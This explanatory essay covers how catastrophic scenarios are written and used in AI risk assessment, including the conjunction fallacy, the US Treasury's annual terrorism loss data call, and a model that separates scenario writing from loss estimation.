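# Catastrophic scenarios in AI risk assessment: how they are produced and kept up to date

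## What a catastrophic scenario is and why risk assessors write them

A catastrophic scenario is a specific, ordered account of events that could lead from some cause to very large harm. Military planners, oil companies, insurers and central banks have all used such scenarios. People who assess the risks of advanced AI write them because there are no past AI disasters from which to estimate how likely one is and how much harm it would do.

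The threshold for "very large" varies widely. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) have in mind a much higher threshold, something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

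### An example, and some things it is not

An invented case makes the terms easier to keep apart. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power and storage, and a great many hospitals, banks and shops depend on a few of them. Suppose somebody writes the following:

1. A criminal group gets hold of an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help.
2. With its aid, the group breaks into the systems that a large cloud provider uses to run its data centres.
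3. The provider's security staff do not notice in time.
4. The group shuts down services in several regions on the same day.
5. The backup systems fail too, and customers wait nine days for full service.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from one hazard, the source of the risk, to a concrete harm. They want the writer to name the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. The cloud story has most of this in rough form (the safeguards are in steps 3 and 5), but it ends with nine days without service, which is too vague a harm to quantify. A better draft would list which hospitals cancelled operations and which employers missed a payday.

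The story is not a forecast, because its author has given no view on how probable the attack is and might think it very unlikely but still worth writing down. Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries and found little evidence that the scenarios organisations develop come true. They advise against relying on scenarios as predictions.

A catastrophic scenario is also more specific than a risk category such as "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". People who list risk categories usually want them to cover every risk without overlapping, which is hard for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries. A list of categories is good for finding gaps, but nobody can estimate the damage from a category until somebody picks an event within it.

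A threat model is closer to a scenario. It is a general description of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. The threat model here might be "criminal groups with modest funds could use AI models to attack cloud providers through flaws in their software." One threat model can produce dozens of scenarios with different targets, dates and endings. Touzet and colleagues mostly keep the term for cases where an adversary means to do harm, but acknowledge that some sources also apply it to accidents. The wider sense suits AI better, since the AI system itself may cause the harm.

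AI developers also run and publish many tests of what a model can do. A tester might give a model a set of hacking exercises and report that it solved 90% of them. That result is relevant to steps 1 and 2 of the cloud story, but not to whether any criminal group wants to attack this provider, how alert the security staff are, or how long repairs take. Touzet and colleagues say that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace the estimate itself.

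### Why past losses mislead

In most fields, risk assessors start from records. Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against actual floods. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and roughly how much harm it does. They don't know how often this drug will cause it, but trials can usually produce enough cases to find out.

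One could try the same with the cloud story, since outages and cyberattacks do have a history, but that history misleads in several ways. It contains no event of the size in question, and people tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible, a habit Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. The pattern of losses may also be shifting. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the worst losses could keep getting worse, or that bad events just short of the worst could become more common as attackers learn. The records also seldom show what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues report that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave this out, even where other sources confirm it. They expect it to get harder to compare attacks with and without AI, because there will be few without it once attackers use it routinely.

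Carpenter and colleagues separate kinds of uncertainty that need different treatment. Their formal model sorts events into the observed, the imagined and the unimagined.

One is that the probabilities are unknown. People might agree on exactly what the cloud attack would look like and still give estimates of its frequency that differ by a factor of a hundred. The economist Frank Knight described this kind of uncertainty in 1921, where people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities.

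The losses are also unknown. Even if the attack were certain to come next year, its cost would depend on which customers lost service, for how long, and how many of them had a second provider. This uncertainty multiplies the uncertainty about how often such attacks happen. If the attack might come once in 50 years or once in 5,000, and might cost $5 billion or $100 billion, the expected loss per year is anywhere between $1 million and $2 billion. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

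The third difficulty is that there are possible events nobody has thought of, so nobody has estimated their risk. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this condition radical uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues think it is especially severe for AI, and that it will be impossible to anticipate every route to extreme harm.

Writing scenarios directly reduces this last difficulty, though it can never remove it entirely. Once an event has been written down, assessors can ask other people about it. Scenarios help only indirectly with probabilities and losses, by describing events in enough detail for someone to estimate them.

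### From RAND to Shell

The scenario method came out of defence planning. According to OpAnalytics, a 1966 report on war games at the US Naval War College noted that players were beginning to use the word "scenario" for what they had previously called the "general situation". The RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran many war games for the US Department of Defense in the 1950s, claims to have pioneered the wider use of scenarios to picture alternative futures. It names Herman Kahn among the key figures.

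Kahn was a nuclear strategist, and nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. AI risk assessors now face the same lack of real cases. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) proposed scenarios as artificial "case histories" to make up for the shortage of real ones. He also valued them because they force an analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion.

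Critics told Kahn that scenarios could be so far from reality as to be dangerous. He replied that a scenario is not a predictive device, and asked how anyone could be sure that it departs from a reality nobody has seen yet. This clever reply could be used to defend almost any scenario, and it fails once someone assigns the scenario a probability.

Companies took up the method when their forecasts began to fail. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how planners in the late 1960s lost faith in projections that extended recent trends, and how the Hudson Institute began a study for them in December 1969. Pierre Wack, at the oil company Shell, became the method's best-known practitioner. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he recalled that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s errors became more frequent and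 sometimes enormous.

Shell's great success story with scenarios is the 1973 oil crisis. According to Shell (2013), a booklet about forty years of the company's own scenarios, its scenario team had asked managers to consider an oil crisis before war broke out in the Middle East that October and Arab states imposed an embargo. The booklet says this left Shell's decision makers "mentally prepared for the worst". This account deserves some scepticism because Shell was describing its own work. Harvard Business Review (2013) makes a weaker claim, that Wack and his colleagues at Shell had foreseen the decade's turmoil "to some extent". One success also proves little about foresight without a count of the failures. Shell doesn't really claim foresight, and today describes its scenarios as "what if?" questions about events that may be only remote possibilities.

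### The trouble with a good story

Many AI risk assessors want to assign a probability to a scenario, which Kahn and Shell mostly did not do. Good writing can distort that estimate, because added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable.

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. Every event that fits "a cloud provider fails after an AI-aided attack" also fits "a cloud provider fails", so the longer description cannot be the more probable one. Judging it more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for this fallacy with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian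 invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together, more than three times as high.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave two contradictory answers. People also meet scenarios one at a time in real life. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate of both happening. An invasion of Poland was unlikely, but it would very plausibly have ended diplomatic relations.

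The arithmetic for the cloud story goes like this. Suppose an estimator thinks step 1 is 70% likely, and each later step 70% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. Every step is more likely than not, and the story reads smoothly. The probability of the whole is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Small changes in the steps matter a lot: at 80% each the answer is 33%, and at 60% each it is 8%. The words "given that the earlier ones have happened" matter too. A model that is good at breaking into systems is probably good at staying hidden in them, so an estimator who judged step 3 in isolation and then multiplied would get too low a figure.

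People who have just learned about the conjunction fallacy are prone to the opposite error, underestimating the total risk. The 17% is the probability of only this one route, and cloud services could fail for nine days in many other ways, most of them individually unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs, slightly more than the five-step story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours a single chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes. A vivid scenario can therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of that scenario while underestimating the chance of that kind of disaster overall. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe made the related point that a model built from a handful of chosen scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk.

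Scenarios still need specific details, because an estimator uses the dates, regions and customers to work out the losses, but those same details distort the judgement of probability. A partial remedy is to ask separately for the probability of the bare outcome, such as any failure of a large cloud provider lasting more than a week, and to check that it is higher than the probability given for the full story. People can follow this rule when it is explained to them. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's dice problems, 76% of 88 Stanford students picked the correct argument when it was shown beside the tempting one, although a similar argument was much less successful in a problem about a woman's personality.

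A different bias affects the earlier choice of what to write about. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the same two psychologists, describes availability, the tendency to judge how plausible a development is by how readily instances or scenarios come to mind. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an expert who puts too much weight on a recent, widely reported system failure. Similarly, an author who has just read about a big cloud outage will tend to write about cloud outages, and a whole team that has read the same news may produce twenty scenarios that are variations on only three. This is the Lucretius problem again, which writing scenarios was supposed to correct. Koessler and Schuett's techniques offer some help. For instance, a team can check its scenarios against a list of risk categories to find any it has missed, or start from a harm and work backwards to its causes.

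### Five jobs

One analyst can write a scenario in a free week, but an organisation that wants to rely on scenarios year after year has to decide who will do each of five jobs.

Scenarios need someone to write them and someone to estimate their probability and cost, which insurers call underwriting. The two jobs require different skills and carry different temptations. An author who has spent a month on the cloud attack may be reluctant to call it a one-in-5,000-year event. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimators need to know both their own field and how AI is changing it, and that few people know both.

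How the results of a risk assessment will be used determines what kind of work is good enough. A rough ranking is enough for a company choosing which of two safeguards to buy first, but a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs something closer to an upper bound on the risk.

Whoever funds a risk assessment may have an interest in its result. An AI developer knows its systems best and can afford the work, but it also has a commercial interest in low risk estimates. The workshop participants thought that one organisation should not both sell services to a developer and later audit it. They also worried that risk modelling has too little money and too few people to keep up with new risks.

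Finally, somebody has to revise the scenarios. The participants did not agree on how often, but most preferred to do it when a much more capable model is released, a new kind of attack appears, or a central assumption fails, rather than only on a fixed schedule. That only works if the author recorded the assumptions. If the cloud provider rebuilds its backup systems next spring, step 5 will no longer hold and the 17% figure will be wrong, but people will keep quoting it unless it is somebody's job to notice.

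## The US Treasury's annual terrorism loss exercise

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack, a new one every year since 2017, and orders insurers to estimate their losses from it. There have been too few large attacks for insurers to price terrorism risk from past claims, which is a milder form of the problem AI risk assessors face. The scenario author and the people who estimate the losses work for different organisations, and this split inspired the mathematical model in *Dark Speculation*.

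### The bargain behind it

Before 11 September 2001, commercial insurance policies in the United States generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, bore about two-thirds of that cost. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress feared that this would delay construction and property sales. In November 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program inside the Treasury.

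Under the programme, insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and in return the government shares extreme losses. The terrorism cover must be on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, though insurers may set the price and customers may refuse it. Before the government pays, the Treasury Secretary must certify that an act of terrorism took place, and the industry's losses for the year must exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total, and the Treasury would pay the other $400 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion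 of losses a year. The Treasury later recovers much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

### One data call, from scenario to total

A data call is a regulator's order to firms to report specified data. Most of the Treasury's data call covers routine figures such as premiums, numbers of policies and amounts of reinsurance. The hypothetical attack appears near the back of the form, on the reinsurance worksheet. The Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps to run the programme, writes the attack scenario.

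The 2026 attack appears in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for large insurers. In the scenario, terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 10 June 2025 and fly it to Ashburn, Virginia, home to the largest concentration of data centres in the world. They blow it up above the ground, causing catastrophic damage to everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an electricity substation. At the same moment, the group sets off malware it had already planted at a large cloud provider, and all of the provider's US operations stop. The date is in the past so that insurers can look up which policies were in force that morning.

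The author then fixes the physical damage, the injuries and the length of the outage:

- Buildings within 100 metres of the explosion are a total loss. Those between 100 and 300 metres away suffer 50% damage, and those between 300 and 500 metres away 25%, with smaller losses from fire on top.
- Of the insured workers in the zone, 40% die. Insurers also get percentages for permanent and temporary disability among the others.
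- A quarter of the cloud services come back after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, a third quarter after 72 hours and the rest after a week.

The last assumption gives an average outage of (18 + 36 + 72 + 168) / 4 = 73.5 hours, or about three days. The author also assumes that the Treasury Secretary quickly certifies the attack as terrorism and that policy exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure do not apply, which settles some legal questions that insurers and their customers might otherwise argue about.

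Treasury's scenario has a precise ending but almost no causal steps, unlike the cloud story in the previous section, which had five steps and a vague ending. It doesn't explain how the terrorists got aboard the plane or planted the malware, or which safeguards failed. An underwriter doesn't need to know any of that. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in an essay proposing a similar exercise for AI, argue that policymakers can also draw lessons about prevention from these scenarios. Policymakers could learn from the Ashburn text that too much of the internet is in one suburb, but hardly anything about how to stop the attack.

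Each insurer then calculates its losses under the scenarios. For the explosion, it mostly needs the addresses of the properties it insures. A data centre insured for $400 million and located 200 metres from the blast counts as $200 million of structural damage and $20 million of fire damage, before the policy's limits and deductible are applied. Losses from the cloud outage are harder to estimate because the insurer has to judge which customers depend on the provider, how much profit they would lose, and which have backups that would keep working. The insurer leaves ransom payments, legal liability and regulatory fines out of this estimate.

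The insurer reports its total loss and the share that its policyholders, the insurer, its reinsurers and the Treasury would each pay. It does this once for property and workers' compensation (insurance that pays employees hurt at work) and again for cyber policies.

Insurers send their answers to an outside data company, Insurance Services Office, which looks for anomalies and passes on only aggregated or anonymised results. The U.S. Treasury's official notice, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), appeared on 25 March. Insurers had until 15 May to respond, with no extensions, because the Treasury had to report to Congress by 30 June.

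Carpenter and his co-authors write that the programme checks its catastrophe estimates every year against similar ones from the states, but the Federal Insurance Office's published comparison is of premiums. Comparing premiums helps check whether firms filled in the form properly, but it can't show whether they estimated the losses from a hypothetical attack correctly.

### Who answers and who pays

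The U.S. Treasury's *Supporting Statement* (2025), which justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, gives an estimate of about 1,015 respondents a year. These include about 90 large insurers, 200 small insurers, 625 captives (insurers that companies set up to insure themselves), and 100 foreign "surplus lines" insurers, which sell cover that buyers cannot get from ordinary licensed insurers.

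Insurers with less than $10 million in eligible premiums don't have to answer the data call. There are 350 to 400 of them each year, with about 0.3% of the market in total. Other small insurers, with both premiums and surplus capital under $1 billion, must answer but get a shorter form without the invented attack. This second group matters more, since small insurers collected about 11% of eligible premiums in 2025 and none of their losses appear in the scenario totals. The Federal Insurance Office thinks including those losses might not change the totals much, but accepts that a few small firms could be badly hit.

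In 2026, insurers with at least 99.7% of large firms' premiums responded. For small insurers the figure was at least 74.1%, down from 86.4% a year earlier, and for foreign insurers it was between 85% and 95%. Captives publish very little, so the Treasury can say only that a "significant majority" of those required to report did so.

Carpenter and colleagues describe the data call as "remarkably cheap" and put the cost at $4 million to $7 million a year, but that figure covers the outlays of the whole programme. For the data call itself, the Treasury expected to pay the outside aggregator between $461,000 and $486,000 a year from 2025 to 2027. It estimated that insurers would spend about 51,000 hours a year on the work, which it valued at about $3.5 million. Neither sum includes the Treasury staff who write the scenario and analyse the answers, and both cover the entire form, of which the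 scenario is a small part. The exercise costs the government little largely because insurers do most of the work unpaid, using staff and software they already have.

### What the totals can tell anyone

The Treasury reports the results to Congress every two years. The table adds up the results for the three groups that answer the scenario question (large insurers, captives and foreign surplus lines insurers). Its figures come from the 2026 report and its predecessor, the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024).

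| Data call | Place of attack | Insured loss | Treasury's share before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

In the Ashburn attack, the explosion destroys or damages eleven data centres and costs these insurers about $1.6 billion in property and workers' compensation claims. The cloud outage costs them about $12.9 billion. Ashburn is the only one of the four attacks in which large insurers would receive federal money, because their losses in the other three stay within their deductibles.

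The $12.9 billion total may be too high for the failure of any single provider, because the Treasury told each insurer to choose whichever large cloud provider would cause it the biggest loss. If insurers chose different providers, the total combines losses from outages that don't happen together in the scenario.

Having hundreds of respondents also doesn't make the estimate as reliable as one might hope. Carpenter and colleagues argue that including nearly all insurers gives better results, and it does improve coverage, since each firm knows what it has insured. But the Treasury adds the answers up rather than averaging independent opinions about the same quantity. The Federal Insurance Office noted in 2024 that many insurers use terrorism modelling tools to answer the question. If a popular tool underestimates how long businesses take to recover, every firm that relies on it will make the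 same mistake, and the Treasury's total will include all of those errors.

Changing the scenario every year also makes the results hard to compare. The nearly tenfold increase in the table from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that terrorism became more dangerous, because the Treasury asked about a different attack each year. To find out whether insurers' exposure is growing, the Treasury would have to repeat an old scenario with new policies.

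### The $240 billion nuclear case

The largest loss in these reports came from modeling rather than a data call. The Treasury has had access to commercial terrorism models since 2021, and for the 2024 report its staff used them to study hypothetical attacks on Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant 36 miles north of Midtown Manhattan. They treated the plant as if it were still running, partly to compare the results with government studies from 1957 and 1975.

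In the milder scenario, a hijacked airliner hits a reactor but leaves the safety systems intact, and the property loss is $3.9 billion. In the worse one, armed attackers disable the safety systems, and 15% to 20% of the plant's radioactive material escapes over several days while the wind blows south. For that scenario, the model estimated $240.8 billion in damage to other people's property, 391,740 injured workers and 24 immediate worker deaths.

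This figure is far larger than any in the table, but most of the loss would be uninsured. Many property insurers exclude nuclear damage. The plant's liability insurer would pay up to $500 million, and a compulsory pool of reactor owners would bring the total available to about $16.1 billion. Beyond that, victims would depend on Congress. The Federal Insurance Office warned against treating such results as "rigid loss or casualty estimates", since modeled casualties have tended to be much higher than those in real nuclear accidents. The 2011 Fukushima accident suggests that the property figure is not unreasonable, as decontamination and compensation had cost an estimated $191 billion by January 2017.

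The ordinary scenarios have the same gap between insured loss and total harm, but it is easier to miss there. The Ashburn total leaves out the losses of businesses that turned down terrorism cover, the part of each loss that policyholders must bear themselves, and all legal liability. It counts a worker's death only as a compensation claim. If a hospital cancels operations because its records are offline, the total may include its lost income but not its patients' suffering. The Federal Insurance Office cites estimates that WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through some 300,000 computers in 2017, caused $4 billion in economic losses, of which $60 million, or 1.5%, was insured.

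### Losses without probabilities

The Treasury asks insurers to estimate what the attack would cost, but not how likely it is. The exercise therefore produces a severity for one event but no frequency, and an insurer needs both to set a price. The Treasury's total is equally consistent with an expected cost of about $146 million a year, if an attack like the one in the Ashburn scenario happened once a century, and about $1.5 million a year, if it happened once in 10,000 years.

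There is a decent reason not to ask insurers how likely an attack is. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) quotes Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group: "Storms don't choose their targets. Terrorists do." Grande added that terrorists keep changing their tactics and that no insurer can model this on its own. The industry wants federal support to continue, so Grande has an interest in describing terrorism as impossible to model, but the point seems right. Insurers know what they have insured in Ashburn but have no special knowledge of whether anyone plans to attack it, so a thousand guesses about that would be much less useful than a thousand inventories.

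The 2026 report also contains some probabilities from a separate study, in which the Federal Insurance Office ran a cyber risk model 10,000 times on artificial sets of policies built to resemble those of real insurers. In one such run, a ransomware worm spreads through a flaw in an operating system. The model gave losses of $3.3 billion or more about once in 100 years, and of $49.2 billion or more about once in 1,000 years. These frequencies are assumptions of the model, not answers from the insurers, and there have been too few attacks of that size to test them against. One can calculate an average yearly loss from such a model (here $239 million), but not from the Ashburn total in the main exercise.

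### A private counterpart at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many firms underwrite insurance, has spent decades studying what it calls realistic disaster scenarios. According to Carpenter and colleagues, its exercises cover climate, terrorism and cyber risks, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. They think the Treasury's exercise achieves more because it involves far more companies (more than 700 in 2017, by one estimate) and because the government can compel them to answer. They doubt insurers would answer on their own.

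The difference in numbers matters less than it appears to, because most of the Treasury's respondents are captives, many of them insuring a single owner. About 90 large insurers collect 78% of the eligible premiums, and 90 is not so far from 57. Lloyd's is also evidence that insurers will take part in such exercises without a US law, at least within an organised market whose members could all suffer from the same disaster. Its exercise covers a wider range of disasters as well. The better argument for a public exercise is that the Treasury can add up losses across competitors, which a private market cannot easily do.

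### What keeps it going

In the 2015 law that renewed the programme, Congress ordered the Treasury to collect these data and required a report on the programme's effectiveness every two years. The Treasury made a voluntary data call in 2016 and has made ten compulsory ones since. Its regulations set 15 May as the yearly deadline. The work is now close to routine. The U.S. Treasury's *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026), written for captive insurers, lists only one change to the form itself, the new attack scenario. The Treasury invited comments in late 2024 on keeping the forms and received one, from an anonymous writer who thought it should not collect the data.

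The law requires the Treasury to collect six kinds of information, such as premiums, prices and the location of insured property, along with any other matters that the Secretary considers appropriate. None of the six is an estimated loss from a hypothetical attack, so the scenario question seems to rest on the final, open-ended item. The Secretary could probably drop that question and still obey the law, but could not drop the whole data call.

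The Treasury mostly replaces its scenarios instead of updating them. Using a new attack each year keeps the writers from repeatedly refining one favourite, and it let the Treasury move to a combined physical and cyber attack in 2026. Because the Treasury does not use any scenario for long, it does not need to decide when one is out of date.

### Expiry dates

The greatest threat to the exercise is that the programme is temporary. Congress created it for three years and has extended it four times, always with an end date. The programme lapsed at the end of 2014, and Congress revived it in January 2015 with the same law that created the duty to collect data. The data call has never been through a lapse, so nobody knows whether the Treasury would keep its staff, contractors and records together during one.

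The current end date is 31 December 2027. Both chambers worked on an extension in 2026, well ahead of that date. At the end of June, the House passed a bill that would have extended the program to 2034 and tightened the deadlines for certifying an attack (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). On 28 September, the Senate unanimously passed a plain extension to 2034. The House passed the Senate's bill on 8 December, according to Hemenway. A day later, President Trump had not yet signed it (Dickerson, 2026, *Group applauds 7-year terrorism risk insurance extension*).

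Insurers and their customers had pressed for an early vote because they were already negotiating policies that would run past 2027, and developers often need terrorism cover to get construction loans. None of this lobbying was about the scenarios. The exercise has lasted because Congress attached it to a subsidy that a large industry badly wants. If the President signs the bill, the Treasury will have to keep collecting data until the end of 2034.

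## A model that separates writing scenarios from estimating their losses

The Treasury asks insurers what a hypothetical attack would cost, but not how often to expect one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell, Mallick and Westray propose a similar exercise for AI that estimates both. In their procedure, which they call "dark speculation", one group writes a detailed account of a disaster and a separate group of underwriters estimates its frequency and loss. Both groups then repeat the process with a new disaster.

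The paper gives a mathematical argument that the procedure produces better risk estimates than waiting for real events. It includes no test of the procedure, so the argument depends on its assumptions, most of all that the estimators are right on average.

### Three classes of events

The model sorts events into those people have observed, those somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Events move between these classes in one direction only. A new kind of disaster becomes an imagined event when somebody thinks of it, and an observed event if it later happens.

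In this model, writing scenarios is meant to identify possible disasters faster than waiting for them to happen, which would eventually reveal them all but cause great harm. It is also meant to address the Lucretius problem, in which people treat the worst event on record as the worst possible and so consider only the observed class of disasters.

The model assumes that nobody forgets an observed or imagined event, and that the author of a scenario records enough detail for others to value the loss, but real organisations lose files and staff. The model also has no way to retire a scenario. If the cloud provider in the earlier example rebuilds its backup systems, the nine-day outage stays in the imagined class at its old frequency until somebody estimates it again.

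### What a scenario must contain

Carpenter and his co-authors give a formal definition of what they call a "loss-inducing catastrophic AI narrative". It must have:

- **Actors**, who may be people, machines or nature.
- **Actions**, taken by people, by machines, by both together, or by forces outside anyone's control.
- **Ordered events**, each linked to another by an action and by an actor who takes part in both, with no relevant event in between left out.
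- **Context**, meaning details such as the place, the date and the number of people exposed.

A stronger version, the "counterfactual" narrative, also needs a turning point where a different action would have averted the loss. In the cloud story this is step 3, because the criminals could not have shut down the services if the provider's security staff had noticed the break-in.

The turning point is for people who want to prevent the disaster. If the estimators put the cloud story's expected loss at $1 billion a year as written and $0.5 billion with a better alarm system, the alarm is worth up to $0.5 billion a year.

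The Treasury's own scenarios fit this definition badly. The paper breaks the Atlanta attack, a car bomb containing radioactive material, into five "happenings": the explosion, its location, the material, its spread, and the date and time. Carpenter and his co-authors admit that these are not in a proper sequence. All five describe a single moment, and none is a turning point. Insurers could still calculate their losses, as with the Ashburn attack. A full narrative matters more for estimating frequency and finding safeguards than for calculating losses.

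### The cycle

The procedure needs an agency to write the scenarios, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, and a community of experienced underwriters. A round has six steps:

1. The agency writes one scenario.
2. The underwriters estimate its frequency and its loss.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
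5. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the cycle repeats.

The figure in step 4 is the "process-knowable risk estimate". It covers observed and imagined events but leaves out unimagined ones, so it would be too low even if every estimate in it were perfect. It also leaves out gradual harm, because the model treats losses as a slow drift with random fluctuations, interrupted by sudden jumps, and the procedure covers only the jumps. The estimate would omit, for example, a type of AI-aided fraud that cost banks slightly more each month.

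A prediction market could in principle do the underwriters' job. Carpenter and his co-authors point out that most such markets cover only outcomes, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before a given date. The underwriters in their model would receive a specific story and have experience pricing such stories.

### The arithmetic

The model assumes that disasters of a given kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that one disaster makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each causes a loss, which averages ξ and has a standard deviation of σ. The expected loss per year is then

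λ × ξ,

and the variance of the yearly loss, a measure of how widely it swings around that average, is

λ × (σ² + ξ²).

Suppose attacks like the one in the cloud story happen on average once in 50 years, so λ = 0.02, and that the loss averages $50 billion with a standard deviation of $30 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = $1 billion a year. The variance is 0.02 × (900 + 2,500) = 68, so the standard deviation is about $8.2 billion. It is much larger than the expected loss because about 98 years in 100 have no attack. This is also why the formula includes ξ², since yearly losses would still vary between zero and $50 billion even if every attack cost exactly $50 billion.

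Now take an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices only a fraction π of this risk. If π = 0.3, the analyst behaves as if attacks came 0.006 times a year, or about once in 167 years. The paper gives the analyst's error as

(π − 1) × λ × ξ = −0.7 × 0.02 × 50 = −$0.7 billion a year.

The analyst also underestimates the standard deviation, putting it at $4.5 billion instead of $8.2 billion. Someone with the most extreme form of the Lucretius problem has π = 0 and misses the whole $1 billion.

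These errors add up across different kinds of disaster. An analyst who overlooked 70% of ten such risks would miss $7 billion a year. This is one reason the paper favours studying several categories in parallel.

Other people may get better at noticing a risk without any formal exercise. If ordinary discussion raises π from 0.3 to 0.8, the analyst's error falls from $0.7 billion to $0.2 billion. The paper therefore finds that the procedure is most useful early, before others notice the risk. Some of that advantage has probably gone for AI-aided attacks on banks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks in April 2026 to discuss the threats from one new AI model, Claude Mythos. The procedure would add more for disasters that senior officials are not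 already discussing.

### If the estimators exaggerate

So far the underwriters have known the true values of λ and ξ. If they instead overstate the frequency tenfold, at 0.2 a year rather than 0.02, they report an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

| Source of the estimate | Frequency per year | Expected loss per year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.02 | $1 billion | none |
| Analyst who notices 30% of the risk | 0.006 | $0.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
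| Exercise with accurate estimators | 0.02 | $1 billion | none |
| Exercise with a tenfold overstatement | 0.2 | $10 billion | +$9 billion |

The exercise is now off by $9 billion, about 13 times the error of the analyst who did nothing, so a government that relied on it would have been better off without it.

The paper's formula doesn't correct for this, because its λ and ξ come from the underwriters. With the inflated frequency, it gives the analyst's error as −0.7 × 0.2 × 50 = −$7 billion. The more the underwriters exaggerate, the more the analyst seems to be missing and the more valuable the exercise looks. The paper measures the analyst's "bias" as the distance from the exercise's own estimate, which equals the distance from the truth only if the underwriters are right on average.

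Carpenter and his co-authors allow for mistakes in the loss estimates by adding a random error to each loss, which makes the exercise less precise and reduces its advantage. If that error had a standard deviation of $40 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses in the example would rise from $8.2 billion to $10 billion. But they assume that the errors average zero, so the expected loss stays at $1 billion. This assumption doesn't fit underwriters who all err in the same direction, perhaps because they read the same alarming news or use the same software.

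Even a moderate overestimate can eliminate the benefit. With π = 0.3, the analyst is off by 70% of the true figure, so the exercise does worse if the underwriters overstate the expected loss by more than 70%. It also does worse if they report less than 30% of the true figure, though that is a larger error as a ratio.

This comparison measures errors in dollars. Measured as a ratio, the analyst's error is a factor of 3.3, and the underwriters could be off by the same factor in either direction and do no worse. Even that is a demanding standard when reasonable people can differ by a factor of a hundred about how often such an attack will happen. Overestimating a catastrophe may be better than underestimating it for a hospital deciding whether to buy a backup system, but this is much less clear for a regulator deciding whether to ban a product.

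More rounds would not necessarily improve the estimates. With real events, estimates improve as records accumulate. One attack in 50 years gives an estimated annual frequency of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, and another century of records would reduce that error. The paper applies the same formulas to events that analysts know "through observation or speculation", but a new scenario does not add evidence the way another year of records does. Fifty rounds will average out the underwriters' independent mistakes but won't reduce any mistake they share.

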